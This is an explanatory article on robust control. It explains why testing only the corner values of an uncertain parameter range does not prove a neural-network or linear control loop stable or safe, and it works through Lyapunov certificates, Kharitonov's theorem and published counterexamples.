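# Why checking the vertices of a parameter range does not verify a neural network control loop

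## What are a neural feedback loop and a vertex check?

A neural feedback loop is a control system in which a neural network computes the input to a physical system, called the plant, from measurements of the plant's state. The plant may be a cart, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. Engineers describe how its state changes over time with equations containing numbers such as masses and friction coefficients, which they usually know only to within a range. A vertex check is a common way to handle this uncertainty. The engineer tests the controller at the corners of the range and, if it passes there, concludes that it would pass everywhere in between. A theorem justifies this conclusion for some properties of some plants, but in other cases it is a guess.

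### The loop

The state x of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with the input, determines what the plant does next. For a cart on a track it consists of position and speed. Suppose that the controller acts at regular instants t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A linear plant under control then obeys

x(t+1) = A(θ)x(t) + B(θ)u(t), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

The matrix A(θ) describes how the state evolves when the input u is zero, and B(θ) describes how u affects the state. The symbol θ stands for the unknown parameters, and π is the controller, a function from states to inputs. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = A(θ)x(t) + B(θ)π(x(t)), which evolves from any starting state without external input. Here θ is constant during a run unless stated otherwise. The controller π does not depend on θ, so the same controller must work for every possible value of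 θ.

In classical linear control, π multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, and the closed loop is again linear, with matrix A(θ) + B(θ)K. When π is a neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed scalar function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The last layer usually omits the activation. One common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the state space into regions with flat sides and applies a different affine rule (a linear map plus a constant) in each. Another common activation is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The output of a tanh network curves smoothly, without such regions.

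Very small neural networks already occur in ordinary control engineering. In the University of Toronto's *LAB 2*, a student exercise in cruise control, students drive a motorised cart with a voltage proportional to the speed error, clipped at plus and minus 13 volts to protect the amplifier. If z is the voltage before clipping, the clipped voltage equals ReLU(z + 13) − ReLU(z − 13) − 13, which is a ReLU network with two neurons. These two neurons are enough to take the loop outside linear theory. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding whether a loop with even one neuron is stable is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm settles every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

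Engineers accept this difficulty because large networks can approximate any continuous control law, including laws that act on camera images. In the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), Everett traces research on networks in control back to the 1960s. Everett also explains that the loop is harder to analyse than the network alone because the network's output at one step changes its input at the next. Any looseness in a bound on the output therefore grows over time.

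### A range of plants and its vertices

Every model of a real system is inaccurate, and Blanchini, in *Lyapunov methods in robustness* (2016), calls a system robust if it meets its requirements under variations as well as at its nominal values. The Toronto cart shows where the variations come from. On a level track Newton's law gives

m·dv/dt = −c·v + u,

where v is the speed, m the mass, c the friction coefficient and u the motor force. Dividing by m leaves two coefficients, c/m and 1/m. The students begin with guesses for coefficients of this kind and adjust them until the model's speed curve lies on top of the measured one. The fit is never perfect, and a cart that later carries a load has a different mass anyway.

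The University of Alberta's cruise control *Example* uses the same equation for a car with a mass m of 1000 kg and a friction coefficient c of 50 N·s/m. If each value could be off by a fifth, the mass lies between 800 and 1200 kg and the friction coefficient between 40 and 60 N·s/m. Plotted with mass on one axis and friction on the other, the possible values fill a rectangle. This rectangle is the parameter range, and its four corners are the vertices. If the controller acts once a second and the acceleration stays roughly constant in between, the speed obeys v(t+1) = (1 − c/m)v(t) + (1/m)u(t), so each vertex is a plant with its own pair of values A = 1 − c/m and B = 1/m.

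| Vertex | Mass (kg) | Friction (N·s/m) | A = 1 − c/m | B = 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, low friction | 800 | 40 | 0.950 | 0.00125 |
| Light, high friction | 800 | 60 | 0.925 | 0.00125 |
| Heavy, low friction | 1200 | 40 | 0.967 | 0.00083 |
| Heavy, high friction | 1200 | 60 | 0.950 | 0.00083 |

A polytope, such as a rectangle, is the set of all weighted averages of finitely many points, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Its vertices are the points in this list that are not weighted averages of the others. Models can be averaged in the same way. The weighted average of vertex models (A₁, B₁) to (A_N, B_N) with weights λ₁ to λ_N is the plant with A = λ₁A₁ + … + λ_N A_N and B = λ₁B₁ + … + λ_N B_N. Control engineers call the family of all such plants polytopic uncertainty.

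Averaging the parameters can give a different model from averaging the vertex models. The midpoint of the rectangle is the 1000 kg car, but an equal mixture of the four vertex models has A = 0.948 and B = 0.00104, which is a 960 kg car. The two averages agree when A and B are affine in θ, meaning that each is a constant matrix plus each parameter times a fixed matrix. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in Control*, a graduate textbook by Scherer and Weiland, treats this affine case as the standard route to a polytopic model. The car's coefficients contain 1/m, so they are not affine in the mass. Every car in the rectangle is still a weighted average of the four vertex models, because the possible pairs (1/m, c/m) happen to fill a four-sided figure with straight edges and those models at its corners. The weights differ from the ones the car's position in the rectangle suggests. For other plants the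 edges can be curved, so that some models in the family are not weighted averages of the four vertex models.

A box in p parameters has 2^p vertices, which is 4 for the car and 1,024 for ten parameters. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (Li, 2026) bounds every entry of A and B separately and looks for one linear controller that stabilises every plant within the bounds. A plant with four state variables and one input has 20 such entries, and if all of them are uncertain, the box has more than a million vertices. The vertex check is appealing because the number of vertices, however large, is finite, whereas the range contains infinitely many plants.

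### Stability and safety

Two properties of a loop matter here, and the first is stability. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in once it is there, such as a pendulum hanging straight down at rest. "Stable" here means what textbooks call asymptotically stable, which is that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it and settle there. Some loops settle from every starting state, but others do so only from a limited region around the equilibrium.

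Stability proofs usually rely on a Lyapunov function rather than a solution to the equations of motion. A Lyapunov function is a positive function of the state that falls along every trajectory and reaches zero only at the equilibrium. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces the idea with the energy of a damped pendulum. The pendulum's motion has no convenient formula, but friction drains its energy at a rate proportional to the square of the angular velocity, so the energy can never rise. The energy loss stops momentarily at the turning points of the swing, where the velocity is zero, but the pendulum cannot rest there, so its energy soon starts falling again. This shows that the pendulum comes to rest, without computing any trajectories. An object whose existence proves a property in this way is called a certificate.

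The argument extends to uncertain plants. Tedrake's example is a quadrotor whose mass and lengths are easy to measure but whose moment of inertia is not. A single function that decreases along the trajectories for every value of the uncertain parameter proves stability for the whole range. This is called a common Lyapunov function, and it makes some vertex checks on linear plants into proofs.

The second property is safety, which means that no trajectory crosses a given limit within a given number of steps. For the car, the limit might be a speed of 30 m/s and the period two minutes. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) expresses this requirement using a set of initial states, a set of states to avoid and a number of steps T. A loop that starts in the initial set must not enter the avoid set at any step up to T. The paper's full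 definition also requires every trajectory to reach a goal. The reachable set at a given time is the set of states the loop can be in, over all allowed starts and parameters.

The exact reachable set of a loop with a neural controller is usually infeasible to compute, so verification tools compute an enclosure, a larger set with a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the enclosure stays clear of the avoid set, so does the loop. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the loop cannot reach. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe or unstable loop verified. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry relies on sampled simulation runs because they scale well, but that these runs provide no formal guarantee. A finite set of runs can miss reachable states. A vertex check by simulation is also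 a sampled test, with the samples placed at the corners. It could improve on other sampling only if there were a reason to believe that the worst case sits at a corner.

### Convex functions peak at a vertex

That reason, where it exists, is convexity. Let J(θ) be a number that measures how badly the loop behaves when the parameters equal θ, for instance the highest speed the car reaches. The requirement is that J(θ) stay below some limit throughout the range. The function J is convex if, for any two parameter values p and q and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

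J(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λJ(p) + (1 − λ)J(q).

In a picture, the graph between two points never rises above the straight line that joins them.

A convex function J on a polytope takes its largest value at a vertex. Scherer and Weiland prove this in one line. Any θ in the polytope is a weighted average λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N of the vertices, so by convexity J(θ) is at most λ₁J(θ₁) + … + λ_N J(θ_N), and this average cannot exceed the largest of the vertex values. If J is within the limit at each of the finitely many vertices, it is therefore within the limit everywhere in the polytope. Scherer and Weiland also prove the same statement for functions whose values are symmetric matrices, the form that stability proofs need.

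The car gives an example in one dimension. If it has a known mass m of 1000 kg and coasts from 10 m/s with the engine off, in this model it travels 10m/c metres before it stops, where c is the friction coefficient. That is 250 m if c is 40 and 167 m if c is 60. At 50 it travels 200 m, which is less than 208 m, the average of the two end values. Everywhere between 40 and 60, the graph of distance against c lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so the distance never exceeds 250 m. A 250 m track is therefore long enough for the whole range, and computing the two end values is enough to find that length.

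Another example is J(θ) = 4θ(1 − θ) for θ between 0 and 1, with a limit of 0.5. J is zero at both ends, so the vertex check passes by a wide margin. Between the ends, J rises to 1, twice the limit, at θ = 0.5, and it exceeds the limit for every θ from about 0.15 to 0.85, or about 71 per cent of the range. Measuring J more carefully at the two ends would not reveal this, because the values there are already correct.

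Convexity is sufficient for the maximum to lie at a vertex, but it is not necessary. A function of one parameter that only rises across the range also has its maximum at an end, whether or not it is convex. Without convexity, the general argument for trusting a vertex check no longer applies, though the check may still give the right answer. Convexity also does not guarantee that the minimum lies at a vertex, so a requirement that some margin stay above a limit needs concavity instead. Affine functions are both convex and concave.

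Whether a vertex check is valid therefore depends on whether the quantity it checks is convex in θ. Convexity can fail even when the plant is linear. A linear plant's stability depends on the eigenvalues of its matrix, which determine whether its motions grow or die out. Scherer and Weiland warn that the largest real part of these eigenvalues is in general neither convex nor concave in the parameters, even when the vertices span the whole range.

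## What does a vertex check prove for a linear plant?

A vertex check can prove that every linear plant in a polytope is stable if it tests the rate at which one fixed Lyapunov function changes along the motion. For a continuous-time plant, this rate is affine in the plant's matrix, so its worst value over the polytope lies at a vertex. Checking the eigenvalues at the vertices does not, in general, prove anything about the plants in between.

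### One Lyapunov function for all vertices

The argument is shortest in continuous time, where the closed loop is dx/dt = Ax and the matrix A includes the linear controller K. Every plant in the family has the same K, so a weighted average of the plants gives the same weighted average of their closed-loop matrices. These matrices therefore form a polytope with vertices A₁ to A_N.

Take V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and xᵀ is the state written as a row. P is positive definite if xᵀPx is positive for every state except zero, and negative definite if it is negative for all of them. Differentiating V along a trajectory gives

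dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

If P is positive definite and AᵀP + PA is negative definite, V is a Lyapunov function and the plant is stable. Conversely, every stable linear plant has such a P. Lyapunov showed this in about 1890, as Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) recount in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*.

With P fixed, no entry of A is squared or multiplied by another entry of A in this expression. For a weighted average A = λ₁A₁ + … + λ_N A_N it therefore splits into

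AᵀP + PA = λ₁(A₁ᵀP + PA₁) + … + λ_N(A_NᵀP + PA_N).

Suppose every bracket on the right is negative definite. For any non-zero x, each term is then a negative number times a non-negative weight, and at least one weight is positive. The sum is negative whatever the weights are, so the same P proves stability for every plant in the polytope. Boyd and colleagues call such a family quadratically stable. The converse also holds because the vertices belong to the polytope, so the N vertex conditions are equivalent to the infinitely many conditions they replace.

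The engineer still has to find P. Each vertex condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), so it requires a matrix that depends affinely on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. The unknowns are the distinct entries of P, and a plant with n state variables has n(n + 1)/2 of them, or ten when n = 4. Horisberger and Belanger noted in 1976 that this search is a convex problem, and the interior-point algorithms of the late 1980s made it fast. A solver either finds a P or shows that none exists.

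For two stable matrices, the search for a shared P can be relaxed slightly. Li, Zhu and Nagahara (2026), in *A Common Lyapunov Matrix Approach to the Exponential Stability*, prove that a shared P exists whenever some positive definite P₁ makes V strictly decrease for A₁ and keeps it from increasing for A₂. They add a large multiple of P₁ to any matrix that works for A₂ alone, and the sum works for both. This helps with proofs by hand, where strict inequalities at every vertex can be awkward to establish.

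The averaging argument can also prove a decay rate and safety. If A_iᵀP + PA_i + 2αP has no positive eigenvalue at any vertex, for some α > 0, every trajectory in the family shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), up to a constant factor. With a shared P, no trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 can leave it, so if this ellipsoid contains the initial states and does not intersect the avoid set, every plant in the range is safe for all time.

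### Plants that move in steps

For a plant that obeys x(t+1) = Ax(t), the change in V over one step is xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x. Now A appears twice in the same product, and the average no longer splits into vertex terms. A standard identity, the Schur complement, removes the difficulty. A symmetric matrix made of blocks, [[Q, S], [Sᵀ, R]], is positive definite exactly when both R and Q − SR⁻¹Sᵀ are. Choose Q = R = P and S = AᵀP. The product SR⁻¹Sᵀ becomes AᵀPP⁻¹PA, which is AᵀPA, so the block matrix

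M(A) = [[P, AᵀP], [PA, P]]

is positive definite exactly when P and P − AᵀPA are. The second of these conditions means that V falls at every step. In M(A) the matrix A appears only once in each off-diagonal block, so M(A) is affine in A. If M(A₁) to M(A_N) are all positive definite, so is M at any weighted average.

The same conclusion follows from convexity, without block matrices. From a state x, the averaged plant moves to the weighted average of the points A₁x, …, A_N x. Because V is convex, its value at that average is at most the weighted average of V(A₁x), …, V(A_N x), which are all below V(x).

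Take the two matrices

A₁ = [[0.5, 0.3], [0, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [0.3, 0.5]],

and let P be the identity matrix, so that V is the squared length of the state. The vertex condition is then that the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA be less than 1. For A₁ the product AᵀA is [[0.25, 0.15], [0.15, 0.34]], with eigenvalues of about 0.45 and 0.14, and A₂ has the same two eigenvalues. Each step therefore cuts the squared length to 45 per cent or less, and the length itself to about 67 per cent. Every plant on the segment between A₁ and A₂ does at least as well. At the midpoint the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA is 0.42. After ten steps, less than 2 per cent of the initial length remains for any plant on the segment.

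### A shared certificate is stronger than stable vertices

This proof did not use the eigenvalues of A₁ and A₂, which are all 0.5. They would still be 0.5 if a larger number a replaced the entry 0.3, but the squared length works as a shared certificate only while a is below 0.75. Once a exceeds 1, the midpoint plant is unstable even though both vertices are stable. The theorem needs a single P that works at every vertex, because finding a separate P for each one only confirms that each vertex is stable.

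The proof also does not assume that A stays the same from one step to the next. V decreases whichever plant in the polytope acts at each step, so the result covers a car that gets lighter as it burns fuel, a load that shifts during the run, or parameters that jump at every step. *Lyapunov-Based Exact Stability Analysis and Synthesis for Linear Single-Parameter Dependent Systems* (Zhang, Tsiotras and Iwasaki, 2010) points out that guarding against arbitrarily fast variation can make the condition too conservative for parameters known to be constant.

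When a = 0.8 in the example, no plant on the segment has an eigenvalue above 0.9, so every constant plant is stable. But if A₁ and A₂ alternate, the state can grow by 8 per cent every two steps, because A₂ is the transpose of A₁ and the largest eigenvalue of A₁ᵀA₁ is 1.08. A shared Lyapunov function of any kind would rule out this growth, so none exists. If the plant's parameter is fixed but unknown, the vertex check therefore fails because of a switching pattern that can never occur.

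One remedy is to let P vary with the parameter. For a single constant parameter θ that enters A affinely, Zhang and colleagues prove that the whole family is stable if and only if a suitable polynomial P(θ) exists, and they bound its degree in advance. For three state variables, the degree need not exceed five. The resulting inequalities are also polynomial in θ, so checking them at the two ends of the range is no longer enough. They convert the inequalities into an exact LMI with extra unknown matrices, but the computation becomes much harder with several parameters.

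The quadratic vertex check is sound, but a plant that fails it can still be stable, even when its parameters vary over time. Boyd and colleagues give the continuous-time pair [[−100, 0], [0, −1]] and [[8, −9], [120, −18]] as an example. No single P works for both, yet the larger of the two quadratics 14x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and x₂² decreases along every trajectory, however the plant moves between the two matrices.

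A vertex check can also require a lot of computation. If all n² entries of a matrix vary in separate intervals, there are 2^(n²) vertices. *A new vertex result for robustness problems* (2007) reduces the number of matrices to test for quadratic stability to 2^(2n), without making the test more conservative. For four state variables, this means testing 256 specially constructed matrices instead of 65,536. The number still grows exponentially with n, and the problem is NP-hard.

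### Families in which stable vertices are enough

Some families of matrices always have a shared certificate. A real matrix A is normal if AᵀA = AAᵀ, as it is for every symmetric matrix and every rotation. The eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ are then twice the real parts of the eigenvalues of A, so the identity is a valid P for every stable normal matrix. If all vertices of a polytope are normal and stable, they share this certificate, and the whole polytope is stable, even though an average of normal matrices need not be normal. Shao and Hou (2010), in *A Complete Method for Checking Hurwitz Stability of a Polytope of Matrices*, credit this result to a 1991 paper by Q. Wang. Zahreddine cites the special case of symmetric vertices.

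In a symmetric interval matrix, each entry varies independently within its own interval, except that mirrored entries must be equal. According to *Positive definiteness and stability of parametric interval matrices* (2017), a symmetric matrix A is stable if and only if −A is positive definite, which means that xᵀAx is negative for every non-zero x. For a given x, xᵀAx is largest when each entry a_ij is at its upper limit where x_i and x_j have the same sign and at its lower limit where their signs differ. This choice depends only on the signs in x, and reversing all of them changes nothing, so only 2^(n−1) matrices need to be tested. For ten state variables, that is 512 matrices instead of all 2^55 vertices. A test that avoids exponential growth is unlikely, since the problem is coNP-hard according to *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016). Allowing non-symmetric matrices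 within the same limits does not change the answer in continuous time, because xᵀAx depends only on the symmetric part of A, which also lies within those limits.

For a 2×2 matrix whose four entries vary independently within intervals, checking the 16 vertices is enough to establish stability over the whole range, even if the matrix is not symmetric. In continuous time, such a matrix is stable exactly when its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is negative and its determinant, a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁, is positive. Both expressions are affine in each entry when the other three are fixed. If either condition fails somewhere in the range, moving one entry at a time to the worse end of its interval therefore leads to a vertex where that condition also fails. The same reasoning works in discrete time, where the matrix is stable exactly when its determinant is less than 1 and 1 plus its determinant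 is greater than the absolute value of its trace. The argument requires the entries to vary independently, so it does not apply to the segment between A₁ and A₂, along which two entries change together.

Kharitonov's theorem is the best-known exact vertex result, and it concerns polynomials. The eigenvalues of a plant are the roots of its characteristic polynomial p(z) = a₀ + a₁z + … + a_n zⁿ, and a continuous-time plant is stable when all of them have negative real parts. Suppose that each coefficient a_i varies independently between a lower limit a_i⁻ and an upper limit a_i⁺. This box has up to 2^(n+1) vertices, but Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that the whole family is stable if and only if four of them are:

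- k₁ = a₀⁻ + a₁⁻z + a₂⁺z² + a₃⁺z³ + …
- k₂ = a₀⁺ + a₁⁻z + a₂⁻z² + a₃⁺z³ + …
- k₃ = a₀⁺ + a₁⁺z + a₂⁻z² + a₃⁻z³ + …
- k₄ = a₀⁻ + a₁⁺z + a₂⁺z² + a₃⁻z³ + …

In each of Kharitonov's four polynomials, the pattern of lower and upper coefficient limits repeats every four terms. *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop* (Stefan, Welters and Elsinger, 2025) applies the theorem to a family with a₀ in [10, 21], a₁ in [46, 50], a₂ in [38, 40], a₃ in [6, 12] and a₄ in [0, 1]. The rightmost root of the four polynomials is −0.25, so every polynomial in the family is stable.

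Their proof uses the values of p on the imaginary axis, z = iω. Powers of iω are alternately real and imaginary, so the even coefficients determine the real part h of p(iω) and the odd ones determine the imaginary part g. Because the coefficients vary independently, the values of p(iω) at a given ω fill a rectangle with the four Kharitonov polynomials at its corners. Suppose that these four are stable but some other polynomial in the family is not. If the coefficients changed gradually from those of a stable corner to those of the unstable polynomial, a root would reach the imaginary axis, and zero would then lie inside the rectangle for some ω.

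Stefan and colleagues rule this out with the Wronskian, hg′ − h′g, which is positive at every real ω for any stable non-constant polynomial. If zero lay in the rectangle at some ω, a weighted average of the corners' real parts and a weighted average of their imaginary parts would both be zero there, so the Wronskian of these averages would also be zero. But that Wronskian is a weighted average of the four corner Wronskians, which are all positive, so it cannot be zero. The family therefore contains no unstable polynomial.

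The rectangle depends on the coefficients being independent, and physical parameters rarely leave them so. Take the car again, with its mass m and friction coefficient c anywhere in the same rectangle as before. Let the controller add a force of 500 times the speed error to 400 times its accumulated sum, and let the engine respond with a lag of one second. The characteristic polynomial is

mz³ + (m + c)z² + (c + 500)z + 400.

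A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when a₁a₂ exceeds a₀a₃. Since c is at least 40, a₁a₂ is more than 540m for every car in the range, while a₀a₃ is 400m, so the loop is stable for all of them. Yet the Kharitonov polynomial k₂, which is 1200z³ + 840z² + 540z + 400, is unstable, because its a₁a₂ is 453,600 and its a₀a₃ is 480,000. No real car has this polynomial, since it combines a mass of 1200 kg in one coefficient with 800 kg in another. When coefficients share a parameter in this way, the four-polynomial test remains sound but can reject a good controller.

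Testing only the polynomials of the four corner cars would avoid the false alarm, but Kharitonov's theorem does not justify that shortcut. The coefficients here depend affinely on shared parameters, so the applicable result is the edge theorem, which requires stability along the edges of the polytope and not just at its vertices. *Stability of Polytopic Polynomial Matrices*, by Wang, Wang and Yu, describes this theorem. For matrices, the coefficients contain products of entries, so the dependence is generally not affine.

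### The premises of the proof

The proof with a shared Lyapunov function rests on four premises.

1. The dynamics are linear. This turns the requirement that V fall from every state into a condition on one matrix per vertex. With a nonlinear controller, checking even a single vertex involves infinitely many states, and neural controllers need additional inequalities before an LMI can do the job.

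2. The plant depends affinely on θ, so that every plant in the range is a weighted average of the vertex plants. Boyd and colleagues' argument also covers some ratios. It is enough that, with the other parameters fixed, each parameter enters every matrix entry as a ratio of affine functions with a common denominator that never vanishes. The car's coefficients 1 − c/m and 1/m have this form, which explains why they caused no trouble.

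3. All plants share an equilibrium. V is zero at only one state, so every plant must come to rest there. Suppose that the cruise controller applies a force of 500 times the difference between 25 m/s and the actual speed. The car then settles at 23.1 m/s if c is 40 and at 22.3 m/s if c is 60. Each car is stable around its own final speed, but no single Lyapunov function of the speed can prove both facts.

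4. One convex certificate serves all the vertices. In discrete time, convexity in the state is what keeps V at the averaged next state below the average of its vertex values. Quadratic functions with a positive definite P always have this property. In continuous time a differentiable V can do without it, because its rate of change is affine in A anyway.

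## Why can a linear family be unstable inside when every vertex is stable?

A family of linear plants can contain unstable plants even when every vertex is stable. The eigenvalues of a matrix depend on products of its entries, and a product that is zero at every vertex can be nonzero at a weighted average of the vertices. This can happen with just two plants that have two state variables each.

### Two stable plants with an unstable average

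In the previous section's example, raise the number a to 2:

A₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

A discrete-time plant is stable when all its eigenvalues have absolute values below 1, and here they are all 0.5. With a weight λ on A₁, the average is

λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂ = [[0.5, 2λ], [2(1 − λ), 0.5]],

and its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 2√(λ(1 − λ)). At the midpoint they are 1.5 and −0.5, so a state with two equal entries grows by half at every step and is 58 times as large after ten. The average is unstable for every λ from about 0.067 to 0.933, which is 87 per cent of the segment.

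Under A₁, the second state variable feeds into the first, but the first does not feed into the second. From the starting state (0, 1), the first variable rises to 2, then decays to less than 0.04 within ten steps. A₂ has only the opposite link. Every mixture of the two has both links, so a disturbance can travel round the loop and return larger. The loop's gain is 2λ × 2(1 − λ), or 4λ(1 − λ), the function used earlier as an example of a peak inside the range. The gain is zero at both vertices, and the plant becomes unstable once it reaches 0.25.

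This failure cannot occur if the links between state variables, taken over all the vertices together, form no loop. Zahreddine (2003), in *Matrix measure and application to stability of matrices and interval dynamical systems*, proves that in continuous time, stable vertices make the whole family stable if a single change of coordinates makes every vertex matrix upper triangular, with only zeros below the diagonal. Any average of the vertices is then upper triangular too, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are averages of the vertices' diagonal entries. Matrices that commute with one another always have such coordinates. According to *Necessary and sufficient conditions for stability of a matrix polytope* (1991), if the vertex matrices are normal, every eigenvalue in the family lies in the smallest convex region that contains the vertex eigenvalues. A₁ and A₂ are not normal,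 and their midpoint has an eigenvalue of 1.5 even though that region is the single point 0.5.

### The vertex theorem of 1983

The two linked entries of A₁ and A₂ change together. If they varied independently between 0 and 2, the range would have a corner with 2 in both places and an eigenvalue of 2.5, and a vertex check would catch the instability. But stable vertices are not always enough for interval matrices, even though all their entries vary independently. In 1983 S. Bialas published a theorem in the *International Journal of Control* stating that they were enough in continuous time. As Wang and colleagues recount, Barmish and Hollot refuted it with a counterexample in the same journal a year later.

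A 3×3 matrix with one uncertain entry is enough to refute the claim. Let t lie anywhere between 0 and 2 in

A = [[−t, −0.5, 3], [0, 0, 1], [1, −4, −1]].

The characteristic polynomial is z³ + (1 + t)z² + (1 + t)z + 4t + 0.5. By the condition for cubics, the plant is stable exactly when (1 + t)² > 4t + 0.5, which simplifies to (t − 1)² > 0.5. Both ends of the range satisfy this, but every t between about 0.29 and 1.71 violates it. Here t is the rate at which the first state variable decays on its own, so adding damping first destabilises the plant and then makes it stable again.

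The belief that stable vertices guarantee a stable family persisted after it was refuted. Jiang published the same claim for discrete time in 1988, and Shi and Zhangs (1989) disproved it in *Correspondence counter-example to sufficient and necessary condition for the asymptotic stability*. In 2007 Greco, in *Comments on "Necessary and Sufficient Vertex Solutions for Robust Stability Analysis"*, found flaws in the proof of another exact test based on finitely many matrices and concluded that the result was incorrect as it stood. Yedavalli, in *Robust Stability of Linear Interval Parameter Matrix Family Problem Revisited*, admits that counterexamples had also been found to earlier vertex algorithms, including Yedavalli's own, and blames the practice of writing the family as weighted averages of vertex matrices. That explanation is doubtful, because when the parameters range over a box and enter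 the matrix affinely, those averages are exactly the family.

In *On the stability of interval matrices*, Franzè, Carotenuto and Muraca trace the difficulty to the characteristic polynomial. Its coefficients are multilinear in the matrix entries. They are affine in each entry when the others are fixed, but contain products of different entries. In the 3×3 example, only one entry varies, so the coefficients are affine. The stability condition still multiplies two of them, which is enough to produce a dip in the middle of the range.

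An exact test does exist for a single segment between two stable matrices. In *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability*, Gurvits and Olshevsky credit it to several papers, including one by Bialas in 1985. One version builds from each matrix A a larger matrix L(A), which is affine in A and whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of eigenvalues of A. If the plant loses stability somewhere on the segment, an eigenvalue reaches zero or a pair reaches ±iω. Some pair then sums to zero, so L becomes singular. L is singular somewhere between the two ends exactly when L(A₂)⁻¹L(A₁) has a negative real eigenvalue −μ, and the weight on A₁ at that point is 1/(1 + μ).

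The test can be applied to the first example by subtracting the identity from both matrices. This gives a continuous-time pair with eigenvalues of −0.5 at the ends and an eigenvalue of 0.5 at the midpoint. The eigenvalues of L(A₂)⁻¹L(A₁) are 1, −0.072 and −13.9. The two negative ones give weights of 0.933 and 0.067, which are the limits of the unstable interval. When a single uncertain parameter enters the matrix affinely, one extra eigenvalue computation is enough to determine whether the whole range is stable.

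### Edges are enough for polynomials but not for matrices

For polynomials whose coefficients depend affinely on several parameters, the edge theorem of Bartlett, Hollot and Huang justifies checking the whole polytope by running the segment test on every edge. The theorem also holds for other stability regions, including the unit disk used for discrete-time plants.

Its proof uses the values p(iω) of all polynomials p in the family at a fixed frequency ω. These values are affine in the weights, so they fill a convex polygon in the complex plane, and each side of the polygon comes from an edge of the polytope. Suppose that all edges are stable but some polynomial inside is not. On the way from a stable polynomial to the unstable one, a root crosses the imaginary axis, so the polygon contains zero at some frequency. At very high frequencies the leading term dominates and the polygon lies far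 from zero. As ω increases, zero must therefore leave the polygon through one of its sides. At that frequency, a polynomial on an edge has a root on the imaginary axis, which contradicts the assumption that the edges are stable.

For a polytope of matrices, the determinant that defines the characteristic polynomial is not affine in the weights. The edges trace curves in the complex plane, and matrices inside the polytope can produce values outside them. Barmish, Fu and Saleh (1988), in *Stability of a polytope of matrices*, gave counterexamples to three conjectures that the polynomial results had suggested. One of them, which Shao and Hou reproduce, is a triangle of 3×3 matrices. With weights q₁, q₂ and q₃, its members are

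A = [[−1, 0, u], [0, −1, v], [−u, −v, 0.1]], where u = q₁ − q₃ and v = q₂ − q₃.

Without coupling to the other two state variables, the third grows at a rate of 0.1. The couplings u and v counteract this growth. The characteristic polynomial is (z + 1)(z² + 0.9z + u² + v² − 0.1), so the system is stable exactly when u² + v² exceeds 0.1. On the edges of the triangle this sum is at least 0.2, so every vertex and every edge is stable. At the centre, where the weights are equal, both couplings are zero and the third variable grows. The unstable region is an ellipse inside the triangle that covers about 21 per cent of its area.

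*Comments, with reply, on "Stability of a polytope of matrices"* (Soh, Foo and colleagues, 1989) records a dispute over one of the counterexamples. Soh and Foo argued that it did not disprove a conjecture about interval matrices. Barmish, Fu and Saleh replied that the counterexample was valid and blamed the misunderstanding on their own imprecise wording.

Checking faces does work if their dimension is high enough. Shao and Hou cite a 1989 result by Cobb and DeMarco that, for n×n matrices, stability on all faces of dimension 2n − 4 guarantees stability of the whole polytope, and that no smaller dimension is enough in general. For n = 3 these faces are two-dimensional, so in the triangle example the only face to check is the triangle itself. For n = 10 they have 16 dimensions.

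Shao and Hou also measured how often instability occurs inside a polytope whose vertices are all stable. They generated random polytopes, shifted the vertex matrices so that each was only just stable, with the largest real part of its eigenvalues at −0.0001, and applied an exact algebraic test to 100 polytopes of each kind. The table gives the percentage that contained an unstable matrix.

| Matrix size | 2 vertices | 3 vertices | 4 vertices |
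|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 33 | 71 | 89 |
| 3×3 | 42 | 72 | 91 |
| 4×4 | 46 | 79 | 96 |

A well-designed loop has more margin at its vertices, so the risk in practice is lower than these figures suggest. But they show that instability inside the polytope is not limited to specially built examples. The exact test was also slow, and two of the polytopes of four 2×2 matrices took nearly 20 minutes each.

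Interval matrices can be tested with less computation by checking the segments that join pairs of vertex polynomials. At each frequency, the values of all the characteristic polynomials lie inside the convex polygon spanned by the values at the vertices. If every segment is stable, so is the whole family, although a stable family can fail this test. Franzè and colleagues count 130,816 segments for a full 3×3 interval matrix, which took 16 minutes to check, and more than two billion for a 4×4 matrix, which they estimated would take 180 days. They propose a much faster test that encloses the eigenvalues in discs, but many stable plants fail it. Of 10,000 random 2×2 interval matrices, 3,130 were stable, and 1,737 of those passed the disc test.

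### Why no efficient exact test is known

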